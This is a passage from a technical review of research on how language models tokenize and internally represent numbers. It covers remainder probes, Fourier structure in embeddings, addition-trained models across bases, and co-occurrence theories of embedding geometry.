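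Results for newer models are mixed. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that correctly placed commas left accuracy similar or improved it in some models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently did badly on numbers with separators.

### What the last chunk leaves out

Researchers can't tell from accuracy how a model represents a long number, so they read the hidden state at the number's last token. How much information the model must carry to that token from earlier ones depends on whether the tokenizer splits the digits from the left or from the right.

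Let $b$ be the last chunk, $m$ its number of digits, and $a$ the number formed by all the digits before it. With cuts from the left, $m$ can be 1, 2 or 3, and

$$n = 10^m a + b$$

$$n \bmod 1000 = 10^m \left(a \bmod 10^{3-m}\right) + b$$

The remainder of 1234 modulo 1000 is 234, so the model has to combine the last chunk, 4, with the last two digits of the preceding chunk, 123. For 12345, it has to combine the last chunk, 45, with only the 3 from 123. For 123456, the last chunk, 456, is already the remainder. When numbers are cut into chunks from the right, the last chunk is always the remainder.

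On a circle of period 1000, the chunk 123 has to contribute a different angle in each case:

| Number | Angle from 123 | Angle from the last chunk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 82.8° | 1.44° | 84.24° |
| 12345 | 108° | 16.2° | 124.2° |
| 123456 | 0° | 164.16° | 164.16° |

The number 123 is at 82.8 degrees on a period-100 circle and at 108 degrees on a period-10 circle. A model whose embeddings contain both circles therefore already has the angles it needs. It still has to select the right one, which is determined by the length of the last chunk.

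### Remainders of numbers up to 999,999

Fu and colleagues trained linear probes on numbers up to 999,999, using the hidden state at the last token in a middle layer. The table gives Cohen's kappa in percent for each divisor. For comparison, the bottom row gives the calculated score of an ideal probe that uses only the last chunk of a number cut from the left, assuming all numbers from 1000 to 999,999 are equally likely.

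| Model | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1000 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.1 | −1.2 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.7 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 88.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 92.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 92.1 | −0.5 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 2.7 |
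| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | −0.4 |
| *Last chunk only* | *100* | *100* | *100* | *99.2* | *91.0* | *about 0* |

Fu and colleagues call this a harder test than probing single-token numbers, because the last token doesn't identify the whole number and the model has to carry information forward from earlier tokens. For Llama 3, however, the last token alone is enough to give most of these remainders. About 90% of the numbers in this range have six digits, so their last token is already the remainder on division by 1000. A probe that used only the last token would score 91.0%, and the Llama models score between 88.4% and 92.1%.

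These scores are therefore weak evidence that Llama 3 carries information forward from earlier chunks. They don't rule it out, because the Llama probes make errors even where the last chunk is sufficient. For the last digit, Llama 3.2 1B scores 98.1%. Its probe for 1000 probably gets some six-digit numbers wrong too, and may make up for them by getting some shorter ones right.

The GPT-2 scores are better evidence. GPT-2's vocabulary has tokens for at most 819 of the 1,000 possible three-digit endings, 000 to 999. For numbers with the other endings, the last token nearly always has only one or two digits. There are 110 strings that short, and a probe given only the last token could predict just one remainder for each. Even with the best remainder for each string, its accuracy on uniformly drawn numbers would be at most about 94%. Probes on both GPT-2 models score higher, so the models' hidden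 states must contain digits from earlier tokens.

How the tokenizers split numbers could explain why the older models with irregular vocabularies do better here than Llama 3. GPT-2's last token often leaves out the hundreds digit, so the model has many occasions to carry that digit forward from an earlier token. Falcon-Mamba-7B also fits the pattern, since it has a token for all but one number below 1000 and scores 92.7%, close to the Llama models.

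This explanation is untested, because Fu and colleagues don't separate the scores by number length or vary the cuts. The probe itself is another possible cause. If the numbers were drawn evenly, only about a tenth of its training examples ended in a short chunk, and these were spread over a thousand classes. Scores for five-digit numbers alone would help test the explanation, since a probe that used only their last chunk would be right 10% of the time. Researchers could also cut the same numbers from the right before giving them to Llama 3. If short final chunks are the cause, the score for 1000 should rise to about the score for 10.

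A larger divisor would test Llama 3 more strictly, because the remainder when a six-digit number is divided by 10,000 includes the last digit of the preceding chunk. Fu and colleagues mention that the remainders stay separable for 10,000, but they publish scores only for divisors up to 1,000.

All the models are at chance for 7. Since 1001 is divisible by 7, 1000 leaves the same remainder as −1, so a six-digit number split into three-digit chunks $a$ and $b$ leaves the same remainder as $b - a$. For 123456, this is 456 − 123 = 333, which leaves a remainder of 4. A model would need the remainders of both chunks, but for most of these models, a probe can't recover the remainder on division by 7 even from a single token's embedding.

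### Reading earlier chunks from the last token

Štefánik and colleagues looked for the earlier chunks directly. They took BBC news texts published after the models' training cutoff or release and replaced the numbers with longer ones of two to six tokens, between $10^3$ and $10^{18}$. They trained sinusoidal probes to recover each chunk from the hidden state at the number's last token.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes recovered the immediately preceding chunk with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens (a billion or more) and was close to zero for the chunk five tokens back.

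The result shows that Llama 3.2 1B carries the preceding chunk forward, although Fu and colleagues measured only 88.4% for remainders on division by 1000 in the same model. The two findings are compatible because a probe can recover the chunk 123 without information about whether it stands for 1,230, 12,300 or 123,000. Computing the remainder requires putting the right digits of that chunk in front of the last chunk. The model may not have done this in the middle layer, or the linear probe may not have learned it. The texts also differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

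The model can still use distant chunks despite the low accuracy, because attention can retrieve a chunk from its own token at any later step, as long as the model can attend to that token. The last token only has to contain what the model uses at that position, and the experiment doesn't test which of the recovered chunks it uses there.

Štefánik and colleagues compared their probes with TunedLens, a general-purpose method that turns the hidden state at each layer into next-token scores. It learns one linear map per layer to match the model's final scores. TunedLens recovered number tokens from at most two positions back, and then with only 50% accuracy. It detected ordinary words from up to five positions back, though often with low probability. The sinusoidal probes show that the model does not drop the earlier parts of a number sooner than other text, at least for the preceding chunk,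 even though TunedLens alone would suggest that it does.

### Jumps at 10 and 100

A number with more digits doesn't always take more tokens. GPT-J's number vectors jump at 100, even though 99 and 100 are both single tokens. Cacioli's *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* tested whether other models have similar jumps and whether the number of tokens causes them.

The study covers the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and four other instruction-tuned models. For the boundary at 10, Cacioli placed the numbers from 4 to 20 in sentences such as "Approximately 12 cases were observed". For the boundary at 100, there were thirteen values between 70 and 130. The hidden states, averaged over four sentences, gave one vector per number at each layer. The analysis then ranked all pairs of numbers by the distance between their vectors and compared this ranking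 with a prediction:

$$d(x, y) = |\log x - \log y| + \lambda\, c(x, y)$$

Here $c(x,y)$ is 1 if the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the boundary and 0 otherwise. The distances follow a smooth logarithmic scale when $\lambda = 0$, and setting $\lambda = 1$ adds a jump at the boundary. The gain is the increase in rank correlation from including the jump, averaged over the 15 to 23 layers per model already chosen for the study's main analysis.

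| Model | Extra tokens at each boundary | Gain at 10 | Gain at 100 | Gain for ordered made-up words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0 | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.012 |
| Llama 3 8B base | 0 | 0.032 | 0.305 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.017 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 0.063 | 0.279 | 0.004 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1 | 0.087 | 0.476 | 0.007 |

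Including the jump improved the fit in each of these layers, for all six models and both boundaries. Cacioli repeated the analysis at 15 and 150, where the number of digits doesn't change. At 15 the smooth scale fitted better in every model, and at 150 including a jump improved the fit by only 0.012 to 0.042.

Distances between neighbouring numbers show the jump more directly. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.42 to 2.29 times as long as the average step elsewhere, including 1.57 in Llama 3 8B Instruct and 1.71 in the base model. Around 15, the ratios were between 0.92 and 1.07.

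For the last column of the table, Cacioli replaced the numbers with seventeen invented words, such as "glorp", and stated their order before each sentence. An arbitrary boundary among these words still produced a small gain. Cacioli describes this gain as three to ten times smaller than the gain at 10, but in Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen it is about half the gain at 10. Some of Llama 3's small gain at 10 may therefore come from just having an ordered list, but its gain at 100 is far too large to explain that way.

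Another control used temperatures from −20 to 100 degrees, with a boundary between cold and hot at about 22. The smooth scale fitted better than a model with a jump at that boundary, and the paper concludes that a difference in meaning alone doesn't produce a jump. This is weak evidence, because the range also includes changes in digit count at 10 and 100 and a minus sign below zero. Any jumps at those points would worsen the fit of the model with a jump at 22.

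### What could cause the jump at 100

Cacioli attributes the larger gain at 100 to changes in both character count and token count, and says the token count changes there in every tokenizer tested. But the paper's own list shows that Llama 3 uses one token each for 99 and 100, and the two Llama 3 versions have the largest increases from the gain at 10 to the gain at 100. For the instruction-tuned version, the paper reports the ratio of the second gain to the first as 12.7, but its published averages give 13.9.

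The explanation doesn't work for the other four models either. In those, the number grows by one token and one character at 10 and again at 100, so these equal changes can't explain why one gain is several times larger than the other.

Part of the difference comes from how the study measures gains. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the smooth scale reached a correlation of 0.92 with the distances around 10 in its best layer, so the correlation could improve by at most 0.08. Around 100, its best correlation was only 0.44. A jump of the same size could therefore produce a much larger gain at 100, so the ratio of the two gains doesn't measure how much larger the jump is.

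The paper also suggests that extra tokens amplify the effect. The two Llama 3 models do have the smallest gains at 10, but at 100 both have larger gains than Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, which all need an extra token there.

The paper's remaining explanation is that the change in character count is enough to cause the jump. But Llama 3, like GPT-J, receives 99 and 100 as single tokens rather than characters, so at least in Llama 3, the jump must be learned from the training text rather than imposed by the input format. In Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi, the extra token may also contribute.

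The controls also don't show whether the jump at 100 comes from the number's length or its hundreds digit. In a digit-wise code, the hundreds digit goes from 0 to 1 at 100, which would produce a jump there. A similar jump would appear at 200, where the length stays the same. The control at 150 can't distinguish the two explanations because the hundreds digit is 1 on both sides, but measuring distances around 200 would distinguish them.

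The boundary also affects answers. Cacioli asked all six models which of two numbers was larger. In every model except Phi-3.5-mini, the gap between the scores of the two possible answers was significantly larger when the numbers were on opposite sides of the boundary than when they were on the same side and equally far apart on a logarithmic scale. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average gap was 8.39 across the boundary and 7.77 on the same side.

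Cacioli also intervened on the hidden states, but only in Llama 3 8B Instruct. While the model compared two numbers, Cacioli pushed these states along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. At layer 5, this changed the difference between the two answers' scores by 0.62, about 70 times the effect of random directions. At layer 16, the change was only 0.02, although the jump is clearly visible there. The difference between the scores was normally about 8, so even the effect at layer 5 was modest.

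Giving a model the same numbers split into different tokens could isolate the tokenizer's effect, but the study lists this control as missing. Llama 3 would suit this test because it also has single-digit tokens. An experimenter could present 10 both as a single token and as the tokens 1 and 0, then compare each version's distance from 9.

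## Training on addition with the tokenizer changed

Comparing released models can't isolate the tokenizer's effect, so Fu and colleagues trained their own models from random weights, each with about 300 million parameters, only on additions of the form $a + b = c$. Without natural text, any periodic structure in the number embeddings had to come from the arithmetic and from how the tokenizer split the numbers.

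These models use one matrix as both the embedding table and the output layer that scores possible next tokens. In the main experiments, each model trained on 3 billion tokens, and only its predictions after the equals sign counted. The researchers used two random seeds with each of two optimizers (the procedures that turn errors into weight updates), the usual AdamW and the newer Muon.

### Nine-digit and three-digit addition

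In the nine-digit task, the model added numbers of one to nine digits, and the tokenizer split the longer ones into chunks of up to three digits. With both optimizers, accuracy on new problems rose smoothly to nearly 100%, the embeddings had sharp Fourier spikes, and linear probes recovered the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

Fu and colleagues also trained a circular probe that correctly predicted the last digit of 84% of held-out number tokens. This confirms that the last digit can be decoded, but not that the digits lie on a circle.

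The three-digit task used all 500,500 pairs of numbers whose sum is at most 999, so every number was a single token. The model went through the whole list about 1,000 times. With Muon, the embeddings developed Fourier peaks, but at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, the outcome depended on the seed. One model memorized its training problems and then abruptly began to solve new ones after 1.6 to 2 billion tokens, according to Fu and colleagues' project page. The other never generalized and didn't learn all its training problems. The circular probe reached 11% on a model trained on this task, compared with 10% for guessing.

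A model can memorize a list of sums without an arithmetic code, so the runs that failed on new problems are weak evidence about which codes suit single-token addition. The run that did generalize is better evidence. That model apparently learned to add without a linearly readable last digit, since Fu and colleagues report near-chance probe scores for the three-digit task as a whole. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on single-token sums, it similarly solved most new problems without any Fourier spikes.

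### Six-digit addition under two tokenizers

The nine-digit and three-digit tasks differ in number length as well as tokenization. To keep the length the same, Fu and colleagues trained on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. A three-digit tokenizer split each number into two tokens, while a six-digit tokenizer gave most numbers a single token.

The model with the three-digit tokenizer developed the spikes and readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10, while the other model developed neither. Changing the tokenizer can therefore determine whether periodic codes form in models trained only on addition, although this change also altered the vocabulary size.

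### How chunks introduce a modulus

Fu and colleagues explain the difference by what the model has to predict. Number the chunks from the right, starting at 0, and let $\gamma_i$ be the carry into chunk $i$. Each chunk of the answer is then

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000, \qquad \gamma_i \in \{0, 1\}, \quad \gamma_0 = 0$$

In 347,268 + 231,915, the right-hand chunks add up to 268 + 915 = 1183, so the model has to write 183 and carry 1. The left-hand chunks and the carry add up to 347 + 231 + 1 = 579, so the answer is 579,183.

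The step from 1183 to 183 favours some codes over others. Suppose a model represents each chunk by some property and adds the properties instead of the chunks:

| Property | 268 | 915 | Result of adding | Value for 183 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Remainder on division by 8 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Remainder on division by 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Position on a number line | 268 | 915 | 1183 | 183 |

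When a sum exceeds 999, dropping 1000 from it doesn't change the last digit or the remainder after division by 8, because 10 and 8 both divide 1000. It does change the remainder after division by 7 and the position on the line. A model could still use these, but it would need an extra correction for such sums.

Single-token addition never needs this correction. In 347 + 231 = 578, nothing is dropped, and all four properties add up correctly. Fu and colleagues point out that the training data would look the same if the addition were modulo 1000 or modulo 1111. A wave of any period would therefore work, which is consistent with the unrelated periods that appeared with Muon.

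Remainders alone don't solve the problem, because the carry depends on the size of the sum. To write 579 and not 578, the model needs to determine that 268 + 915 is at least 1000. The claim that every output position is a problem modulo 1000 is also slightly too strong, because 1000 is never subtracted from the leftmost chunk's sum if the answer is no longer than the numbers being added.

Studies of small models that add digit by digit support this division into a sum and a carry. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found that the first layer of a two-layer model mostly adds the digits in each position. The second layer's attention then determines which positions receive a carry, and that layer's per-position network adds the 1. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) also found that models compute a yes-or-no carry for each digit. The outputs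 of the attention heads that do this form three clusters, one for each class of carry.

### From 1000 to 2, 5 and 10

The argument so far favours every divisor of 1000, including 4, 8, 25 and 125. But the near-perfect scores that Fu and colleagues report are for 2, 5 and 10. To get from the modulus to its divisors, they use the total power at all multiples of the frequency $1/T$:

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} \lVert F(\ell/T) \rVert^2$$

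They argue that the training task pushes the embeddings towards a high $\Phi_{1000}$ and that power at every divisor of 1000 follows, but the second step doesn't hold mathematically. With a thousand number embeddings, $\Phi_{1000}$ covers every frequency except 0, so it measures only how much the embeddings differ from one another. It is large for any thousand clearly distinct vectors, periodic or not. Only 9 of its 999 terms belong to $\Phi_{10}$, and all nine can be zero even when $\Phi_{1000}$ is large. For example, a single circle of period 1000 gives every chunk its own angle and represents addition modulo 1000 correctly, yet has no power at periods 10, 5 or 2.

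Short periods might predominate because they are easier to learn. The last digit of 183 depends only on the last digits of the numbers being added, here 8 and 5, so a model can learn the rule from 100 pairs of digits instead of a million pairs of three-digit chunks. Knowing the last digit also narrows the possible answers from a thousand to a hundred. But the same rule works for single-token sums, where no short-period code formed, so ease of learning can't be the whole explanation.

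Another reason may be how Llama 3's tokenizer, the default in the study, splits numbers. It cuts them into three-digit chunks from the left, so if the numbers were not padded, the model received 1417 + 268 = 1685 as 141 | 7 and 268, with the answer 168 | 5. The final 5 is a sum modulo 10, to which the token 268 contributes only its last digit. An answer that ends in a two-digit chunk requires a sum modulo 100. If the lengths of both numbers are drawn evenly from one to nine digits, more than half of the answers end in a chunk of one or two digits. A code that works in all these cases has to fit the moduli 10, 100 and 1000, whose only common divisors besides 1 are 2, 5 and 10.

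Padding every number with zeros to a multiple of three digits would test this idea. All chunks would then line up, and the advantage of 2, 5 and 10 over 4 and 8 should shrink.

### Addition in base 15 and base 16

Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16 to check whether the periods come from the decimal system. They don't report how the tokenizer split the numbers in bases 15 and 16. The table assumes three-digit chunks, as in base 10, but single-digit tokens would give the same predictions except for periods 4 and 8 in base 10 and period 9 in base 15.

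| Base | Modulus of a chunk | Small divisors the modulus favours | Remainders the probes could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1000 = 2³ × 5³ | 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 | 2, 5, 10 |
| 15 | 3375 = 3³ × 5³ | 3, 5, 9, 15 | 3, 5, 15 |
| 16 | 4096 = 2¹² | 2, 4, 8, 16 | none |

The base-15 result strongly supports the general idea, because periods 3 and 15 have no special role in decimal arithmetic but appeared once the base made them useful. In base 16, however, the Fourier peaks were at arbitrary frequencies and probe accuracy stayed at chance.

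The researchers use the Chinese remainder theorem to explain the contrast. If two numbers have no common factor, the remainders on division by each determine the remainder on division by their product. So a decimal digit's parity and its remainder on division by 5 determine the digit. For example, an odd digit that leaves 3 on division by 5 must be 3. A model can therefore replace addition modulo 10 with two independent additions, one modulo 2 and one modulo 5. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but base 16 can't be split this way because 16 is a power of 2.

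Waves of periods 2 and 5 are enough to distinguish all ten decimal digits, so a model working in base 10 doesn't need a wave of period 10. In base 16, waves of periods 2, 4 and 8 all give the same value for 3 and 11, so the model also needs a wave of period 16.

The modulus argument doesn't explain the missing code for parity. In base 16, dropping 4096 from a sum never changes whether it is odd or even, because 4096 is even. Parity is therefore as easy to add in base 16 as in base 10, and it rules out half of the possible answers in both. Parity is harder to add in base 15, because dropping 3375 changes the parity of the sum. The argument thus predicts a parity code in bases 10 and 16 but not in base 15, and only base 10 is known to have produced one.

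Circular codes can also arise without coprime factors. Fu and colleagues cite earlier networks that learned addition modulo 113, a prime, by placing numbers on circles. Their explanation fits digits better than chunks. The coprime factors of 1000 are 8 and 125, so a model that split its chunks this way should represent remainders modulo 8 and 125, not just modulo 2 and 5.

The base-16 model may have failed to learn addition. The paper gives no accuracy for it and describes only one model per base, although changing the seed alone altered the outcome in the three-digit task. Or the model may have learned waves that don't match any small divisor. Adding angles works for any wave that completes a whole number of turns over 4096 numbers, and if that number of turns is odd, the wave gives each chunk its own angle. A linear probe couldn't read parity from a few such circles.

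Testing more bases would help distinguish these explanations. If coprime factors matter, bases 12 and 14 should behave like 10 and 15, while 9, 13 and 17 should behave like 16. Training with several seeds per base would show whether the base-16 result is reliable.

### Vocabulary size and other differences

The six-digit tokenizer changes the vocabulary size and the frequency of each number token, as well as the modulus. A token for every number below a million would require an embedding table with about a billion parameters, while the rest of the model has 189 million. If training again lasted for 3 billion tokens, each number would be the correct answer about 500 times on average, compared with about 500,000 times in the three-digit task. The embeddings could lack structure just because each one received too little training. Fu and colleagues do not report the vocabulary size or whether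 this model learned to add.

The three-digit task uses common tokens, but it has only 500,500 different problems, so the model can memorize them all. Six-digit addition has about 500 billion problems with a sum below a million, far too many to memorize. Neither single-token task produced codes for 2, 5 and 10, which gives some support to the modulus explanation because each task lacks the other's main weakness.

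Four-digit addition would avoid both difficulties. A tokenizer with two-digit chunks needs about 100 number tokens. One with a token for every four-digit number needs 10,000, and its embedding table would have only about 10 million parameters. There would still be 50 million addition problems whose sums fit in a single token.

An even simpler experiment would keep the tokenizer fixed and change the arithmetic. A model with a token for every number up to 999 could learn addition modulo 1000, where 268 + 915 = 183. If periodic codes appeared here but not in ordinary three-digit addition, the modulus would be responsible rather than the number of tokens.

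The models use the same matrix for embeddings and outputs, which limits how far the results generalize. Any structure a model needs to produce answers automatically appears in its embeddings. With separate matrices, the periodic structure might form only on the output side, and an analysis of embeddings would miss it. The shared matrix can't explain the contrast between tokenizers, because all the models have it.

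Fu and colleagues also changed the tokenization of the inputs and the answers together in every experiment. Baeumel and colleagues separated the two in their 2026 experiments on output supervision. They trained small models with about 3.4 million parameters on three-digit addition, tokenizing the inputs and the answers independently as either single digits or whole numbers. The models read and wrote digits from right to left, so each carry was available before it was needed. The table shows the average accuracy of the five best models of each type and the answer digits that a circular probe could decode just before the model started writing.

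| Input | Answer | Correct sums | Digits read by the circular probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | Units |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | Units |
| Digits | Whole number | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | None |

Models that wrote digits also learned more quickly and reliably, whatever form their inputs took. This supports the part of the modulus argument that says the pressure comes from the answer.

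The last two rows complicate this explanation. In both, the answer is a single token and nothing marks a modulus, yet the probe recovered all three digits when the inputs were digits and none when they were whole numbers. So the form of the input seems to matter too. This may be because a model that reads digits has to add them column by column, even if it writes the result as one token. The lower accuracy in the last row may also explain the difference, although those models still got 85.7% of units digits right. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that these models encode the digits in some non-circular form, which agrees with the three-digit results of Fu and colleagues.

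### What a single-digit tokenizer should produce

None of the models that Fu and colleagues trained used a single-digit tokenizer, but their formula extends to one by replacing 1000 with 10:

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 10$$

This favours codes for periods 2, 5 and 10, as before. The two tokenizers should differ for remainders modulo 4 and 8. Both numbers divide 1000 but not 10, so only training with aligned three-digit chunks rewards codes for these remainders.

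A table of ten digit embeddings allows only five periods, so finding the expected ones would be weak evidence for the modulus. The prediction has to be about how much power each period gets. Unstructured vectors would on average have two ninths of their power at each of the periods 10, 5, 10/3 and 5/2, and one ninth at period 2. A clear excess over these shares at period 10, 5 or 2 would be evidence for the modulus.

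A circle in the usual order also has no advantage for addition modulo 10. Multiplying every digit by 3 and keeping only the last digit of the result preserves every sum. For example, 7 + 8 gives 5 with a carry. The multiplication turns 7 and 8 into 1 and 4, which add to 5, and it leaves the original answer, 5, unchanged. A circle in the order 0, 7, 4, 1, 8, 5, 2, 9, 6, 3 therefore works just as well. Any advantage of the usual order has to come from the carry, which depends on the size of the digits.

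The experiments by Baeumel and colleagues come closest to a direct test. In their models that write numbers digit by digit, the units digit can be read from the hidden states. But the circular probe can't establish the order of the digits, and the researchers didn't examine digit embeddings.

In multiplication, as in addition, each digit of the result is a sum plus a carry, modulo 10, though the carry can be much larger than 1. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, a small model with single-digit tokens learned to multiply two four-digit numbers. A PCA plot of its embeddings shows the digits on a circle in the usual order. This is better evidence for a circle than a fitted probe would give, because PCA doesn't use the digits' values.

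In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model on the same task and found the pentagonal prism in its final hidden states, with even and odd digits on separate pentagons. A constant plus waves of periods 10, 5 and 2 accounted for a median of 99% of the variation across digits in those states, compared with 84% in the embeddings. The same fit would account for about 56% of the variation in unstructured vectors, because the waves span five of the nine dimensions in which ten points can vary. The variation in the embeddings is therefore concentrated in the predicted periods, but less strongly than the 84% alone would imply.

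The two models have the same kind of tokenizer and the same task, yet different waves dominate, so the tokenizer doesn't determine the shape. It doesn't guarantee a periodic code either. The prism model learned with written intermediate steps that Bai and colleagues gradually removed, and it solved every test problem. An identical model trained without those steps solved about 1%, and its hidden states showed no obvious pattern. The comparison used the hidden states that predict the third digit from the right, a digit the failing model also eventually learned to predict. A model can therefore write a sum modulo 10 without a visible periodic code, although a three-dimensional PCA plot could miss a weak one.

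## What corpus counts predict about number geometry

Most language models learn their number embeddings from ordinary text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) propose that the shapes of embeddings follow from how often words occur near each other. Their theory explains why months form a circle and historical years form an open curve. It should also apply to number lines, which they name as an example, but they tested it on months, years and places.

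### From co-occurrence counts to waves

The theory starts from word embedding methods such as word2vec, which learn a vector for each word only from the words that occur near it. Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together within a short window of text. Karkada and colleagues use the normalized matrix

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\frac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

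The product $P_iP_j$ is the rate at which two words would appear together if they were unrelated. An entry is 0 if the pair appears together exactly that often, and positive if it does so more often. A number therefore doesn't get larger entries just because it is common.

An eigenvector of $M$ is a list of values, one per word, that multiplication by $M$ only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that word2vec approximately learns the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Coordinate $\mu$ of word $i$ is

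$$W_{i\mu} = \Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}$$

where $\Phi_{i\mu}$ is the value of eigenvector $\mu$ for that word and $\lambda_\mu$ is the eigenvalue.

Now suppose that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between two items, so that January and February co-occur about as strongly as November and December. Let $C(d)$, the kernel, be the entry for items $d$ steps apart. On a closed loop such as the calendar, multiplying $M$ by a wave gives

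$$\sum_j C(i-j)\,e^{ikj} = e^{iki}\sum_d C(d)\,e^{-ikd}$$

where the $i$ in front of $k$ is the square root of $-1$. The result is the same wave times a constant, so waves are the eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue is the Fourier transform of the kernel. Each wave has a cosine and a sine version with equal eigenvalues, and together they form a circle.

Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence between months, and between years, falls off roughly exponentially with distance. If the items occupy positions $x$ from −1 to 1 and the kernel is $\exp(-|\Delta x|/\sigma)$, with a correction on a loop for repeated trips around it, wave $n$ has the amplitude

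$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}$$

On a loop with many items, $k_n = \pi n$, so each wave makes a whole number of turns. On an open line the amplitude formula is the same, but the ends change the frequencies:

$$k_n = \begin{cases}\dfrac{(n+1)\pi}{2} - \arctan(\sigma k_n) & n \text{ odd}\\[2ex] \dfrac{n\pi}{2} + \arctan\dfrac{k_n}{1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k_n^2} & n \text{ even}\end{cases}$$

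Odd-numbered waves are sines and even-numbered ones are cosines. Wave $n$ makes about $n/2$ turns from one end of the line to the other.

These formulas matched word embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, and the predicted shapes also appeared inside Gemma 2 2B. The curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that their co-occurrence depends on more than the distance between them. The theory tends to get the overall size of the embeddings wrong, though it predicted the relative strengths of the waves correctly. The size is off because the theory assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, while about half are negative in the Wikipedia data.

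Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the calculation for the names of the months on a much smaller corpus of 17 million words. A kernel that depends only on distance explained 87% of the variation in the months' co-occurrence. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the actual embeddings, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the month names.

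### A smooth number line has no spike at 10

The open-line result applies to the numbers 0 to 999 if they are spaced evenly between −1 and 1. Suppose co-occurrence falls by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) for every 50 numbers of distance, so $\sigma = 0.1$. A wave of period 100 is then about the 20th on the list and has a tenth of the slowest wave's power (squared amplitude). A wave of period 10 is about the 200th and has roughly 1/900 of the slowest wave's power.

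The predicted spectrum has no spike at period 10. Low power alone wouldn't rule one out, because a spike only has to stand above its neighbours. But the 199th wave is about 1% stronger than the 200th, and the 201st is about 1% weaker. A different $\sigma$ would change how steeply the power falls, but it would still fall steadily. The predicted shape is a smooth open curve, with broad bends from the slow waves and ripples from the fast ones.

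Such a curve encodes size well. Karkada and colleagues prove that when the curve is a loop, a linear probe can recover an item's position from the slow waves, and the error shrinks as the probe includes faster waves. They confirmed this for the years from 1900 to 2020. But a smooth kernel predicts no code for last digits.

A small extra regularity in the counts would change this. If the embeddings reproduce $M$ exactly, so that the dot product of $e(m)$ and $e(n)$ is $M_{mn}$, the definition of the Fourier transform gives

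$$\lVert F(\nu)\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m,n} M_{mn}\cos\big(2\pi\nu(m-n)\big)$$

For the kernel above, the power at period 10 is about 0.11. Adding 0.01 to every entry for two numbers with the same last digit makes such pairs co-occur about 1% more often. This adds $0.01 \times N/10 = 1$ to the power at periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, and nothing at frequencies between them. The power at period 10 is then ten times that of its neighbours. Co-occurrence still depends only on distance, but the kernel now has small bumps at distances 10, 20, 30 and so on.

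Musical chords are a real example of a bumpy kernel. Storan and colleagues counted how often the 24 major and minor chords occur near each other in 371 Bach chorales. From these counts, they predicted the chord embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The embeddings follow the circle of fifths, where neighbouring chords are seven semitones apart. Chords one semitone apart are therefore 150 degrees apart, so the dominant wave is fast.

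A spike could also come from round numbers alone. Adding 0.1 to the entries for pairs of multiples of 10 produces an equally high spike at the same five periods. This change breaks the distance rule, because it raises the entry for 20 and 30 but not the entry for 23 and 33. It also provides much less information about last digits. A probe that could only distinguish multiples of 10 from other numbers would name the last digit correctly 20% of the time, for a kappa of 11%.

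### Spikes from token frequencies

Fourier spikes can arise even without co-occurrence, since the raw token frequencies that Fu and colleagues counted already have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. These peaks reflect how people use numbers. People often round, and a round number can stand for a range of values. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, analyzed 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, where 100 occurs 14,819 times, compared with 881 for 99 and 429 for 101.

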